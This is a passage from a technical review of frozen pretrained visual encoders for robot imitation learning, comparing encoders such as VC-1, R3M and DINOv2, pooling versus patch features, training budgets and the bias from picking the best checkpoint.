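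Adding ImageNet improved the score by 1.5 points for the larger network and 2.1 for the smaller. Well over half of the larger network's net gain comes from Adroit, where its score rose from 52.7 to 59.3, with uncertainties of 4 to 5 points on each figure. I would not conclude much from that alone, but the smaller network also improved, and on five of the seven benchmarks, so adding photographs of objects and animals at least did not make the robot encoder worse.

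More images did not help every task. The larger network trained on Ego4D and manipulation video was the best encoder for picking up objects with a mobile robot, at 68.6% compared with 63.2% for VC-1.

Increasing the network from 86 to 307 million parameters raised the average score by 1.3 to 3.3 points, depending on the image collection. Mobile picking improved most, by about 6 points averaged over the five collections, while image navigation and the three-fingered robot fell by less than a point. The choice of images could matter more than network size, since the smaller network trained on everything (66.2) beat the larger one trained on Ego4D alone (63.5). The size comparison matches images and updates but not compute, because the larger network needs several times as much computation per image.

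### Did the encoders train equally long?

Majumdar and colleagues state that every encoder received the same number of updates. If so, the number of passes over the data times the number of frames should be the same in every row of their appendix table.

| Collection, as labelled | Passes | Frames listed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D + navigation | 289 | 3,538,291 | 1.02 billion |
| Ego4D + manipulation | 414 | 3,289,962 | 1.36 billion |
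| Ego4D + both | 236 | 4,340,820 | 1.02 billion |
| Ego4D + both + ImageNet | 182 | 5,621,987 | 1.02 billion |

In the table in the paper by Majumdar and colleagues, one row's figure is a third too high, and there is no row for Ego4D alone. The frame counts in the top two rows also look swapped, because elsewhere the paper gives 3,538,291 as the count for manipulation, while 3,289,962 is exactly the total for Ego4D and only one of the two navigation collections. Two online copies of the paper print the same figures, so the discrepancies are not limited to one copy.

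If the row labels are swapped, the navigation encoders trained at least a third longer than the others, and this could explain part of their lead. If the labels are right, the manipulation encoders had the extra training and gained little from it, which would strengthen the case for navigation video. The 414 may also be a misprint.

Adding navigation video to manipulation video raised the average from 64.4 to 67.2 for the larger encoder and from 63.0 to 64.1 for the smaller one. Under either reading of the labels, more image presentations can't explain the gain, because the encoders trained on both kinds of video had 1.02 billion and those trained without navigation video had at least as many. The comparison that adds ImageNet is also valid under either reading, since the encoders with and without it all had 1.02 billion.

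### Ordinary photographs and the robot's own images

*An Unbiased Look at Datasets for Visuo-Motor Pre-Training* (Dasari, Srirama and colleagues, 2023) compared image sets of equal size, including ImageNet and Ego4D. It found that older vision datasets such as ImageNet were surprisingly competitive, and that the kind of images mattered more than the number. This fits the gain VC-1 got from ImageNet and is evidence against the assumption that a robot encoder has to learn from first-person video.

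Majumdar and colleagues also pretrained encoders by masked autoencoding on only frames from the robot task itself. For the suites with few demonstrations, they used at most 50,000 frames, about a hundredth as many images as VC-1 was trained on. These encoders beat frozen VC-1 on DeepMind Control (77.6 against 66.9) and on the simulated three-fingered robot (80.4 against 71.7). They did worse than VC-1 on the other five benchmarks, and on a real Franka arm they reached 35% against VC-1's 70%. A small set of closely matching images can evidently replace millions of others when the scenes are simple and hardly vary.

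### Swapping encoders inside a fixed policy

Several studies from 2026 hold the policy and its training fixed and change only the encoder. Of these, *HARP-VLA* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating data from method. It starts from a single encoder, DINOv2 and SigLIP side by side, and adds small trainable layers that apply only to robot images. It trains these layers on videos of people and robots, including matched pairs showing the same task, so that a robot clip gets features similar to those of its matching human clip. It then freezes the encoder, trains the same policy on 18 tasks from RLBench, a suite of simulated arm tasks, and tests it on 75 episodes per task.

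| Loss on the matched pairs | Matched frames | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None (original encoder) | none | 37.6% |
| Contrastive loss from earlier work, with its own pooling | 24 million | 35.1% |
| Pull the two clips' features together | 24 million | 40.8% |
| Bring them closer than they were before training | 24 million | 43.4% |
| The same, and closer than to unmatched clips | 24 million | 46.6% |
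| The same | 6 million | 42.1% |
| The same | 1.2 million | 40.7% |

With the same videos and training budget, success ranged from 35.1% to 46.6% depending on the loss and pooling. Cutting the matched frames to a twentieth lowered success with the best loss by 5.9 points. With those 1.2 million matched frames, the best loss still did as well as a loss that only pulls features together did with 24 million. Each success rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points from chance in the 1,350 test episodes, and retraining the policies would add more, so the 3-point difference between the top two losses is less certain than the overall 11.5-point range.

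The 9-point gain over the original encoder combines the effects of data and method, because the original wasn't trained on the added robot video. The experiment also compares only variants of DINOv2 with SigLIP, so it can't show whether that was a good starting point.

Zeng and She (2026), in *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale*, asked whether the best encoder for a small policy is also the best for a large one. They used two vision-language-action models, which are policies built around a language model that takes in images and a written instruction. SmolVLA has 450 million parameters and π0.5 has 3.3 billion. They replaced each model's own encoder with one of four others and froze everything except a thin connecting layer, which they trained for 2,000 gradient steps on batches of 8. That is 16,000 examples, less than one pass through the training set. They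 measured the squared error of the predicted actions on held-out demonstrations from two groups of LIBERO tasks, so lower scores are better.

| Encoder | SmolVLA, spatial | SmolVLA, object | π0.5, spatial | π0.5, object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.0706 | 0.0628 | 0.0267 | 0.0215 |
| DINOv2, small | 0.0734 | 0.0675 | 0.0256 | 0.0217 |
| FastViT | 0.0929 | 0.0794 | 0.0283 | 0.0221 |
| RepViT | 0.1557 | 0.1351 | 0.0459 | 0.0357 |

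SigLIP comes first in SmolVLA on both the spatial and object tasks with every random seed. In π0.5, the larger model, DINOv2 leads SigLIP by 4% on the spatial tasks, but the gap is smaller than the spread between seeds, and with one of the three seeds the two encoders are equal to four decimal places. The top three are nearly tied on the object tasks. SigLIP's lead therefore seems to disappear in π0.5, but the results don't establish that DINOv2 is better there. RepViT, the smallest of the four encoders, comes last in every comparison.

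How the encoder was connected mattered more than which of the top two encoders was used. SmolVLA's own encoder is also a SigLIP, and with its original connection the error on the spatial tasks was 0.0544, compared with 0.0706 for the attached SigLIP. Also training a small number of weights inside the attached SigLIP reduced its error by 22% in SmolVLA and 13% in π0.5.

Zeng and She report that the original models succeed at essentially none of the LIBERO tasks when they control the simulated robot, because the models were trained on a different robot with different actions. Zeng and She therefore measured only action error and make no claim about success. This is a bigger problem for using the results to choose an encoder, because action error is a poor guide to success.

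### Predicting success without training a policy

The evidence on action error comes from Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*. They looked for an easy way to predict which frozen encoder would give the best policy, and proposed measuring how accurately the true state of the scene can be read from the encoder's features. A simulator provides each object's position, orientation, shape and material, as well as the robot's joint angles, the gripper's pose and the lighting. They trained linear layers to predict these from the features, using a box around each object to indicate which one to describe.

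For each property they record a result *r*, scaled so that higher is better, and place it between the worst and best encoder in the comparison. The final score is the average over all properties:

**score = average of (r − r_worst) / (r_best − r_worst)**

An encoder's score therefore depends on which others are in the comparison. Adding one very bad encoder can compress the differences between the rest.

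One study tested nine encoders, including R3M, CLIP, DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder, in four simulated settings with 50 demonstrations per task. It then compared several measurements that take little compute with the success rates of the trained policies. The table gives each measurement's correlation with success rate across encoders, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

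| Measurement | MetaWorld | RoboCasa | SimplerEnv, Google robot | SimplerEnv, WidowX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene state | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Success with five demonstrations | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Action error | 0.02 | −0.34 | −0.47 | −0.39 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.59 | 0.24 | −0.66 | −0.25 |
| Segmentation | −0.27 | 0.53 | −0.48 | 0.05 |

Scene state is the best predictor in all four settings, and the only one that works in every setting. The correlation with action error is weak regardless of its sign. But with only nine encoders, a correlation of 0.69 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.93, so the agreement between settings is stronger evidence than any single correlation.

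Dong and colleagues also measured how much success rates differed between encoders ranked in the wrong order. For each encoder, they took the largest such difference, then averaged these across encoders. For scene state, the average was 1 to 7 percentage points, depending on the setting. On a real arm, with five of the encoders and two tasks, the simulated score again correlated strongly with success.

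Something else could still explain both an encoder's good score and its usefulness. To test this, Dong and colleagues trained five encoders further on MetaWorld, with and without an extra loss for predicting the scene state. Success was higher with the extra loss for all five, rising for example from 76.5% to 80.1% for CLIP and from 64.8% to 71.2% for the masked autoencoder. This suggests that capturing the scene does help, although the extra loss also gave the encoders labels that the policy loss did not.

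### What to use a ranking for

An overall average is a poor basis for choosing an encoder, because the rankings change so much between tasks. In the benchmark of Majumdar and colleagues, frozen R3M came first among the existing encoders on Adroit, MetaWorld and DeepMind Control. On image navigation it scored only 30.6%, while a frozen transformer with random weights scored 45.2%. VC-1 has a higher average than R3M, 68.7 against 58.0, but someone training a table-top arm on a few demonstrations would have done better with R3M. Nair and colleagues found that the order of PVR and CLIP also depended on the camera viewpoint, though R3M stayed ahead of both.

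Rankings are more reliable for ruling out weak encoders than for choosing the best one. RepViT was far behind in both of Zeng and She's policies, so either result alone would have been enough to drop it. The order at the top is much less stable, and differences of a point or two, such as VC-1's 1.2-point lead over the larger MVP, are too small to choose an encoder by. The results in *Patch Policy* that favor DINOv2 and WebSSL are likewise only a reason to shortlist them.

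When encoders differ in several ways at once, their ranking can't show which difference caused the results, so any explanation needs separate evidence. Dong and colleagues compared nine encoders that differ in pretraining images, loss, network and size. They attribute R3M's good results in SimplerEnv to pretraining on real robot images, but R3M was pretrained on video of people.

The remaining step is to test the shortlisted encoders on the robot task, with the control head that the final policy will use. Results from a very small pilot can be misleading. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, success with five demonstrations correlated with success with 50 in two settings but hardly at all in the other two. Comparing the success rates of two or three encoders with the full set of demonstrations is therefore safer than comparing ten with a handful each.

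## Training the control head: features, demonstrations and gradient steps

Training a policy on a frozen encoder takes five steps:

1. Run the encoder once over every recorded image and store the features.
2. Rescale the features to a common range.
3. Append the joint readings.
4. Train the head to predict the demonstrated actions.
5. Choose which saved version of the head, called a checkpoint, to run on the robot.

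The choices within these steps can matter more than the choice of encoder. *Patch Policy* compared five encoders with the same type of head. The policy placed an average of 1.68 cubes with the best encoder and 0.96 with the worst. Averaging the best encoder's patch features into one vector cut its score from 1.68 to 0.25.

### Storing the features

Storing features saves computation because training uses each image many times. In the smallest kitchen dataset of Nair and colleagues, five demonstrations of 50 timesteps each give 250 images. Training runs for 20,000 gradient steps on batches of 32, so the head processes 20,000 × 32 = 640,000 examples and sees each image about 2,560 times. With stored features, the encoder runs 250 times instead of 640,000. The remaining computation is training the head, which has roughly 0.6 million weights, most of them in the layer that connects R3M's 2,048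 features to the first 256 units.

Stored features are useful only if the encoder computes features the same way on the robot. A ResNet contains batch-normalisation layers, which in training mode rescale their inputs using statistics of the current batch. An image's features then depend on which other images share its batch, even if the weights are never updated. Nair and colleagues' example code therefore switches R3M to evaluation mode after loading it. Images must also be resized and cropped the same way when the features are stored and when the robot runs.

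Pooled features take up almost no space, but patch features can take up more than the images. The small DINOv2 in *Patch Policy* outputs 256 × 384 = 98,304 numbers per image, or 197 kilobytes at two bytes per number. A group of ten LIBERO tasks has 500 demonstrations, each recorded by two cameras, and demonstrations in the three shorter groups average 125 to 149 moments. Patch features for one of these shorter groups would fill 25 to 29 gigabytes, which is manageable on one computer, compared with about 0.1 gigabytes for pooled features. The object-search data of Majumdar and colleagues has 12.1 million recorded moments and would need nearly five terabytes at 196 patches of 1,024 numbers per moment.

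The main drawback of storing features is that it rules out fresh image augmentation, which changes each image at random every time it comes up in training. Shifting an image by a few pixels changes its features, and computing the new ones requires running the encoder again. Hansen and colleagues' from-scratch network owed its gains to such shifts, but a head trained on one stored set of features per image gets no such variation.

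A compromise is to store features for several altered copies of each image. Ten copies of the 250 kitchen images would take 2,500 encoder runs, far fewer than 640,000, but the head would train on ten fixed variations of each image instead of an unlimited number. Ten copies of a large set of patch features may also not fit on the disk.

### Rescaling the features

The numbers an encoder outputs can differ widely in size, and they may be much larger or smaller than the joint readings beside them. Without rescaling, the largest inputs dominate the head's early training. Nair and colleagues put a batch-normalisation layer at the input of their head to deal with this. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, did the same job in advance on stored R3M and VC-1 features. For each feature *z*, they computed the mean μ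 and standard deviation σ over the training data, then used

**rescaled feature = (z − μ) / σ**

They kept the same μ and σ when the policy ran on the robot. Recomputing them from the robot's own images would be a mistake, because the head would receive different inputs for the same scene than it did during training.

This formula can also amplify irrelevant changes. If a feature barely varies in the demonstrations, with σ = 0.001, and a new lamp shifts it by 0.05, the head receives an input of about 50, far outside the training range. R3M's training pushes many features towards zero, so some could easily be almost constant in a small dataset. Adding a small constant to σ, or capping the rescaled values, limits this effect.

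### Adding joint readings and time

The simplest way to include joint readings is to append them to the pooled feature, as Nair and colleagues do. Joint readings help most when the camera's view is poor, for instance when the gripper hides the object it is about to grasp. But the head can rely on them too much. If the object is always in nearly the same place, the arm's position alone almost determines the next action, and the head can reach a low loss while making little use of the image. *Patch Policy* leaves joint readings out of its simulated comparisons, so those scores depend on vision.

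Even with joint readings, the head may not be able to tell how far the task has progressed. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, describe a gripper that moves down to a cube, stops, closes and moves up again. The images on the way down and on the way up differ in only a few pixels, so their features are almost the same, but the correct actions are opposite. If the demonstrations contain equal numbers of moves of −1 and +1 for what is effectively one input, the head minimises

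**(a + 1)² + (a − 1)²**

which is smallest at *a* = 0. The policy has learned to stay still. A head that can represent several possible actions, such as one trained by flow matching, avoids the average but still has no way of knowing which move is due.

Their remedy is to add the time elapsed in the episode to the features, encoding the number of steps so far as 64 numbers with sines and cosines of different frequencies. They tested this with 14 frozen encoders on ten MetaWorld tasks, with 25 demonstrations per task. On the bin-picking task, where success had been below 50%, adding the time raised it by 16.4%. This also helped more on average than giving the head the three previous frames' features and the differences between them, although VC-1 did slightly better with the previous frames. Neighbouring frames have such similar features that their differences are often close to zero.

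Adding the clock improved both R3M and VIP considerably, VIP by about 15%, even though both had learned from the order of video frames. R3M's loss makes the features of frames that are close in time similar, but this similarity does not indicate whether the gripper is moving down or up. Tsagkas and colleagues also tried encoders that process video and found them less effective than image encoders.

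A clock works well only if the task proceeds at a predictable pace. If the gripper drops the cube, the clock keeps running, and the head may keep issuing commands as if the gripper still held it. MetaWorld's demonstrations come from a scripted expert, so their timing is probably more regular than a human operator's. Tsagkas and colleagues argue that the script does not fully explain the gain, because their demonstrations were not synchronised. They expect problems in long tasks with several stages and suggest resetting the clock after each stage.

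### Pooled or patch features

A head with two or three layers expects one short vector, which is partly why early work pooled. To use patch features, *Patch Policy* needs a head that accepts a long list of vectors, and it uses a transformer:

1. The frozen encoder turns each image into 256 patch vectors (with DINOv2 or WebSSL).
2. The policy joins the patches of the last few images into one sequence. With five images, that makes 1,280 vectors.
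3. It adds a learned marker to each vector for its place in the sequence.
4. The transformer combines information across the vectors. A patch can use every other patch in its own image and in earlier images, but none in later ones.
5. The policy reads the next action, or a short run of actions, from the output at the last patch of each image.

Step 4 depends on the attention mask, which controls which vectors can exchange information. The usual mask for transformers that predict sequences lets each vector use only those before it, which makes little sense for patches of an image because they have no order in time. With a diffusion head, which produces actions by gradually removing noise, this mask cut the average number of cubes placed from 1.24 to 0.11. It made almost no difference with VQ-BeT, the other head, which picks from a learned set of typical actions and adds a correction. VQ-BeT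 reads its action from the last patch, which can use information from all the others even with this mask.

The paper compares patch features with two kinds of pooling, using the same frozen WebSSL encoder. It scores Push-T by how much of the target area the pushed block covers, LIBERO Goal by success rate, and the other two tasks by how many of the two blocks end up in place.

| Task | Head | Class token | Average of patches | Patch features |
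|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | VQ-BeT | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Push-T | Diffusion | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| LIBERO Goal | VQ-BeT | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| LIBERO Goal | Diffusion | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| BlockPush | VQ-BeT | 0.77 | 0.84 | 1.68 |
| BlockPush | Diffusion | 0.99 | 1.34 | 1.65 |
| Cube | VQ-BeT | 0.23 | 0.25 | 1.68 |
| Cube | Diffusion | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.73 |

Patch features help greatly when the robot has to place two blocks, but they don't help on LIBERO Goal. On Push-T, the benefit depends on the control head. With a diffusion head, averaging the patch features works as well as keeping them separate.

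On a real Franka arm with frozen DINOv2, patch features beat the class token on all three tasks: 70% against 60% for inserting a cable, 85% against 65% for collecting pens, and 90% against 70% for hanging up a tool. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so none of these gaps is convincing alone. Across all three tasks, patch features succeeded in 49 of 60 trials and the class token in 39, a difference of about two standard errors. Training used 50 to 101 demonstrations per task, or 18 to 45 minutes of recording.

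*Patch Policy* also tested the head with fewer patches. A small convolutional network, trained along with the head, compressed the 256 DINOv2 patches before they reached the transformer. Push-T coverage fell from 0.69 to 0.52 with 64 patches, then hardly changed, with 0.53 for 16 patches, 0.51 for four and 0.48 for one. The paper concludes that fine spatial detail is crucial, but losing detail would probably have kept lowering coverage between 64 patches and four. Most of the loss came with the first reduction, when the network was added, so the network itself may have caused the drop. Passing all 256 patches through the network without reducing their number would have tested this.

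Patch features also need a larger head. With VQ-BeT on Push-T, coverage of the target rose from 50% to 69% as the trainable part grew from about 3.6 to 29.5 million parameters. Coverage was 7% with the smallest diffusion head and 83% with the largest. Training the DINOv2 version took 6.5 hours on one L40S graphics card, even with stored features, compared with 24 GPU-hours for ACT, whose vision network is trained from scratch. The policy takes 11 milliseconds per step to run, compared with 5.8 for a version with a pooled ResNet-18. Both are fast enough for most robot arms.

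Learned pooling sits between these options. Tsagkas and colleagues attach one trainable layer to the frozen encoder, which gives each patch a weight and adds up the weighted patches. For a trainable vector *q*, called the query, and patch vectors *fᵢ*:

**weight of patch i = exp(q · W_K fᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · W_K fⱼ / √d)**

**output = Σᵢ weightᵢ × W_V fᵢ**

Here *d* is the length of *q*, and training adjusts *q* and the matrices *W_K* and *W_V*. If *q* comes to match patches that show the gripper or the cube, those patches contribute much more to the output than patches of the tabletop. The head still receives a single vector, so it can stay small. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025), a later paper on this module, notes that robot policies had mostly pooled patches to save computation rather than to filter out distractions.

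Learned pooling raised average success on unaltered MetaWorld scenes only from 63.1% to 66.4%. It helped more when the researchers changed the lighting or the table's texture. A deeper head with the same number of extra parameters did not match it, so added capacity does not explain the gain.

Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies*, tried the same kind of pooling on six harder simulated tasks from the MimicGen suite, with 100 demonstrations per task. Success was near zero with the encoder frozen. Fine-tuning the encoder raised success to 36.0%, about the same as an older pooling method (35.7%) and somewhat better than plain averaging (30.9%).

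The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the encoders differ in how much spatial detail they keep. Tsagkas and colleagues used large encoders, and their transformers supply well over a hundred patches per image. Wang and colleagues used a ResNet-18, the smallest common ResNet, whose last layer outputs a three-by-three grid for the 76-by-76-pixel images they describe. If the frozen network has already mixed a small object's features with those of its surroundings, reweighting the nine vectors in that grid cannot recover the object.

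Wang and colleagues' own method takes features from an earlier ResNet layer, which has a ten-by-ten grid, and sets the query from the gripper's position and state, so that the policy attends to different parts of the image as the task proceeds. It reached 52.7%. The older learned pooling scored about 17 points lower at the same layer, so a finer grid alone is not enough. The early layers were fine-tuned, so this is weak evidence about frozen encoders, but it fits Parisi and colleagues' finding that earlier ResNet layers often suit control better than the last one.

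### PredVLA: a head of under a million parameters

*PredVLA* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) uses a policy far smaller than the large transformer heads, with 675,732 trainable parameters on top of a frozen ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The ResNet turns each of two camera images into a pooled feature of 512 numbers, which a fixed linear projection reduces to 96. A frozen language network turns the written instruction into another 64 numbers. The head is scarcely larger than Nair and colleagues' two-layer one, but it learns a group of ten tasks instead of a single task.

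The head is a recurrent network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. It predicts image features, joint readings and the next action, but unlike an ordinary cloned policy, it never receives the features or readings as direct inputs. At every control step, an optimiser compares the last 40 steps of predictions with what the cameras and joints recorded, and makes ten small corrections to the internal state to reduce the error. The corrected state then produces the action, while the network's weights stay fixed. Each cycle takes 46 milliseconds on a current graphics card.

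Sawada and Kasahara compared it with a transformer and an LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network) of nearly the same size, trained by behaviour cloning on the same stored features and demonstrations. The figures are percentage success rates on four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Head | Spatial | Goal | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredVLA | 83.2 | 88.4 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| Transformer | 24.9 | 30.8 | 15.5 | 7.7 |
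| LSTM | 15.9 | 16.9 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

These differences are large and come from 14 training runs of PredVLA per group. They show that a tiny head on an ordinary frozen ResNet can do well on LIBERO, but they are much weaker evidence of how useful the ResNet's features are to the robot while it moves. Observations reach the policy only through the corrections, so with the corrections turned off, the policy knows only the instruction. On the three groups of shorter tasks, this blind policy still succeeded 77.3% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the full policy in the same seven runs.

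Cameras and joint sensors together therefore added about nine points during execution. The starting positions in these tasks apparently vary so little that a memorised movement usually works. This may also be why pooled features did as well as patch features on LIBERO Goal, since a task that a blind policy can often complete does not require much spatial detail.

The image features seem to have mattered more as prediction targets during training. In Sawada and Kasahara's ablations of PredVLA, a version without the corrections or the variables they act on scored 63.9%. When they also removed the prediction of observations and fed the observations in directly, success fell to 11.6%. A side experiment helps to separate the effects of these two changes. Keeping the predictions and adding a direct visual input lowered success from 63.9% to 48.6%, so the direct input was itself harmful in this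 small network. Covariate shift is a likely reason, since a policy that ignores its observations can't react badly to unfamiliar ones.

Cloning on pooled features can score much higher than the two cloned heads did. In *Patch Policy*, a VQ-BeT head on a pooled WebSSL feature reached 95% on LIBERO Goal, with a transformer of only six narrow layers. The two papers are not directly comparable, because that policy had a stronger encoder and received its goal in a different form. Still, the result suggests that Sawada and Kasahara's baselines were far from the best that cloning can do, even though they tried four learning rates for each and trained both for longer than PredVLA.

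The deployed head has 0.68 million parameters, but training it involves fitting many more values. Alongside the weights, the optimiser fits 256 numbers for each timestep of every demonstration, which are discarded when training ends. For 500 demonstrations of average length, that adds 16 to 19 million temporary values.

### How many demonstrations and gradient steps

The table lists the training budgets of several imitation experiments. The last column gives the number of times training uses each recorded moment, so the budgets can be compared.

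| Experiment | Demonstrations | Training | Uses of each moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues, Franka Kitchen | 5, 10 or 25 per task | 20,000 steps, batches of 32 | 2,560, 1,280 or 512 |
| Nair and colleagues, Adroit pen | 25, 50 or 100 | 20,000 steps, batches of 32 | at least 256, 128 or 64 |
| Tsagkas and colleagues, MetaWorld | 25 per task | 80,000 steps, batches of 128 | at least 2,340 |
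| Majumdar and colleagues, MetaWorld | 25 per task | 100 epochs | 100 |
| Majumdar and colleagues, Adroit and DeepMind Control | 100 per task | 100 epochs | 100 |
| Majumdar and colleagues, pushing a cube with three fingers | 100 | 1,000 epochs | 1,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, MimicGen | 100 per task | 500 epochs | 500 |
| Sawada and Kasahara, each LIBERO group | 500 (50 per task) | 30,000 steps, batches of 32 | about 1,920 |
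| Majumdar and colleagues, object search in Habitat | 77,000 | 360 to 400 million moments | 30 to 33 |

The figures marked "at least" assume every demonstration runs to the maximum length. The figure for Sawada and Kasahara assumes each item in a batch is a whole demonstration. Majumdar and colleagues give the length of the object-search training as 360 million moments in one place and about 400 million in another.

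Imitation learning with a frozen encoder can use anywhere from five demonstrations to 77,000. The largest number is for object search, where people recorded about 950 demonstrations in each of 80 simulated homes. Object search needs this many because the robot has to find things in homes it has never visited. A table-top arm that always faces the same table has much less to learn, so it needs fewer demonstrations.

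The number of gradient steps varies almost as much, even for the same task suite. With 25 MetaWorld demonstrations per task, Tsagkas and colleagues trained on each timestep more than twenty times as often as Majumdar and colleagues. Each study's results apply to the amount of training it used, and an encoder that looks weak after 100 epochs might look better after 1,000.

### Whether steps or data set the limit

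Nair and colleagues' experiments suggest that a lack of data, not of training, limited their policies. They trained for 20,000 steps at every dataset size, so larger datasets meant fewer uses of each image, but success in the kitchen and on Adroit still rose with more demonstrations. Overtraining on the small datasets can't easily explain this, because they scored each run by its best checkpoint, and getting worse later in training didn't lower that score. R3M's lead over other encoders stayed about the same as the data grew, so within this range more demonstrations didn't make up for a weaker encoder.

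In the kitchen example, the kitchen's position changes between episodes, so five demonstrations show five positions, and training on each image another thousand times doesn't add a sixth. The 250 moments are also far from independent, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A head with 0.6 million weights can easily memorise 250 actions. After that, further steps mostly change how it behaves between the demonstrated positions, where there is no data to guide it.

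Gao and colleagues ran into both limits on a real WidowX arm that had to put a fork into a container. They first tried 300,000 gradient steps, the number they used for policies with a trainable encoder. With frozen R3M features, the training loss was still fairly high, so they increased the number to 500,000. Training for a million steps lowered the loss further but made the robot perform worse. Their diffusion head had to learn to remove many different levels of noise from each recorded action, which is probably why it could benefit from so many more steps than Nair and colleagues' head.

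Without reported success rates for the different training lengths, the size of the decline is unknown, and the best length for another task could be quite different. Still, the decline is a useful warning that the training loss can keep falling after the policy has stopped improving.

More training did not fix the frozen encoders' poor performance in that study. The demonstrations varied one factor at a time, such as the type of fork or the height of the table, while the test varied two at once. The results table shows the number of successes out of 27 combinations.

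| Visual encoder | Successes |
|---|---|
| Frozen R3M | 2 |
| Frozen VC-1 | 0 |
| From scratch | 5 |
| Trained first on a large set of other robot demonstrations | 15 |

Gao and colleagues noticed that the arm moved more jerkily with the frozen encoders. They conclude that frozen encoders are not effective for handling new combinations. The gap between 2 and 5 successes is too small to mean much, but the gap to 15 is large enough to be meaningful. Part of the difference may arise because the R3M and VC-1 policies used features computed in advance, while the policies with trainable encoders learned from randomly cropped, resized and recoloured images. The policies with frozen encoders also didn't get the goal image that the others received. The result therefore reflects this whole way of using R3M and VC-1, not just freezing.

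The same study shows that the variety of demonstrations matters as well as their number. Two policies with trainable encoders each learned from 160 demonstrations of the fork task, plus the same earlier robot data. One policy's demonstrations varied the forks, containers and tables, while the other's repeated a single arrangement. On 90 new combinations, the first policy succeeded 59 times and the second 22 times. Another 50 demonstrations would probably help more if they covered new positions and objects than if they repeated those already recorded.

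A simple test can show whether a particular robot is limited by too few demonstrations or too few gradient steps. It compares a control head trained on all the demonstrations with one trained on half of them, using the same number of gradient steps. If success drops sharply with half, more demonstrations will probably help. If it hardly changes, doubling the steps is worth trying before recording new demonstrations.

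### Choosing a checkpoint without flattering the result

Longer training can make a policy worse, so researchers save checkpoints during training and choose one. Nair and colleagues tested the policy in the simulator every 1,000 steps, 20 times in all, and reported the best success rate. Majumdar and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint on the test set, and *Patch Policy* selects the best checkpoint of each run.

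This makes every policy look better than it is. A measured success rate is partly luck, and the highest of 20 measurements is likely to be one where the luck was good. If the true success rate is *p* at all *k* checkpoints, and each test uses *n* new episodes, the best measured rate is on average about

**p + c √( p (1 − p) / n )**

where *c* depends on the number of checkpoints and is about 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. For a policy that truly succeeds half the time:

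| Checkpoints tested | Episodes per test | Expected best result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 63% |
| 50 | 50 | 66% |
| 20 | 500 | 54% |
| 20 | 4,200 | 51% |

The second row matches the schedule of Wang and colleagues, who tested every ten epochs for 500 epochs in 50 simulated scenes. The last row matches Majumdar and colleagues' image navigation, where thousands of episodes make the inflation negligible. In practice, inflation is usually smaller than the table's figures because early checkpoints perform worse and are unlikely to score highest. It is also smaller if every test reuses the same starting positions, though the selected checkpoint may then be one that happens to suit those positions.

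Averaging over several training runs doesn't remove the bias from reporting the best checkpoint, because luck inflates that checkpoint's score in every run. The bias matters less when comparing methods within one paper, since they all benefit from it. But a method benefits more if its success rate varies widely between checkpoints or if it is tested at more of them.

Choosing a checkpoint on one set of episodes and reporting its success rate on another avoids selection bias. A researcher might test 20 checkpoints on 50 episodes each, pick the best, and then run only that one on 500 episodes with new starting positions. The success rate on those 500 episodes is an unbiased estimate for the chosen policy, even if luck helped it score best in the first test. The extra episodes are easy to run in a simulator. If there are enough demonstrations to hold a few out, action error on those can first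 reduce the number of checkpoints to test. Gao and colleagues chose a checkpoint by held-out action error when they trained on other robots' data. But action error predicted success poorly across encoders in Dong and colleagues' tests, so it shouldn't be the basis for the final choice.

Choosing among 20 checkpoints on a real robot, with 20 attempts each, would take 400 attempts before the final evaluation. The practical alternative is to fix the length of training in advance and test only the last checkpoint, as Gao and colleagues did with their fine-tuned policies and Wang and colleagues did in their real-robot trials. This may miss a better policy from earlier in training, but it avoids inflating the result by picking the best checkpoint. The result isn't comparable with another paper's best of 20 checkpoints, because the difference in reporting alone could produce a gap of ten points.

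## Measuring success: simulated benchmarks, real robots and altered scenes

The success rate of a policy on a frozen encoder depends on the tasks, the robot and the scene as well as on the encoder. Nair and colleagues tested R3M on twelve simulated tasks and measured a success rate of about 62%. R3M beat training from scratch by more than 20 percentage points and CLIP and PVR by more than 10, and it came first on eleven of the tasks.

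Each task's score is an average over three camera positions, three numbers of demonstrations and three training runs. This makes the ranking more reliable, because an encoder can't come first just by doing well from one camera position. But the 62% is an average across these settings, not the success rate of any one policy. Someone with one camera and 25 demonstrations would likely get a different figure, probably a higher one on the kitchen tasks, where success rose with more demonstrations.

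The other test was the comparison with CLIP on a real robot arm in a student's apartment. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials of each task.

| Job | R3M | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer | 8 | 7 |
| Putting a face mask in a drawer | 3 | 1 |
| Putting lettuce in a pan | 6 | 0 |
| Pushing a mug to a goal | 7 | 4 |
| Folding a towel | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 28 of 50 (56%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |

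Nair and colleagues' apartment experiments did not include a policy trained from scratch. The 56% success rate is therefore evidence for R3M over CLIP, but it doesn't show whether a frozen encoder beats training from scratch on a real robot.

### CortexBench and its average

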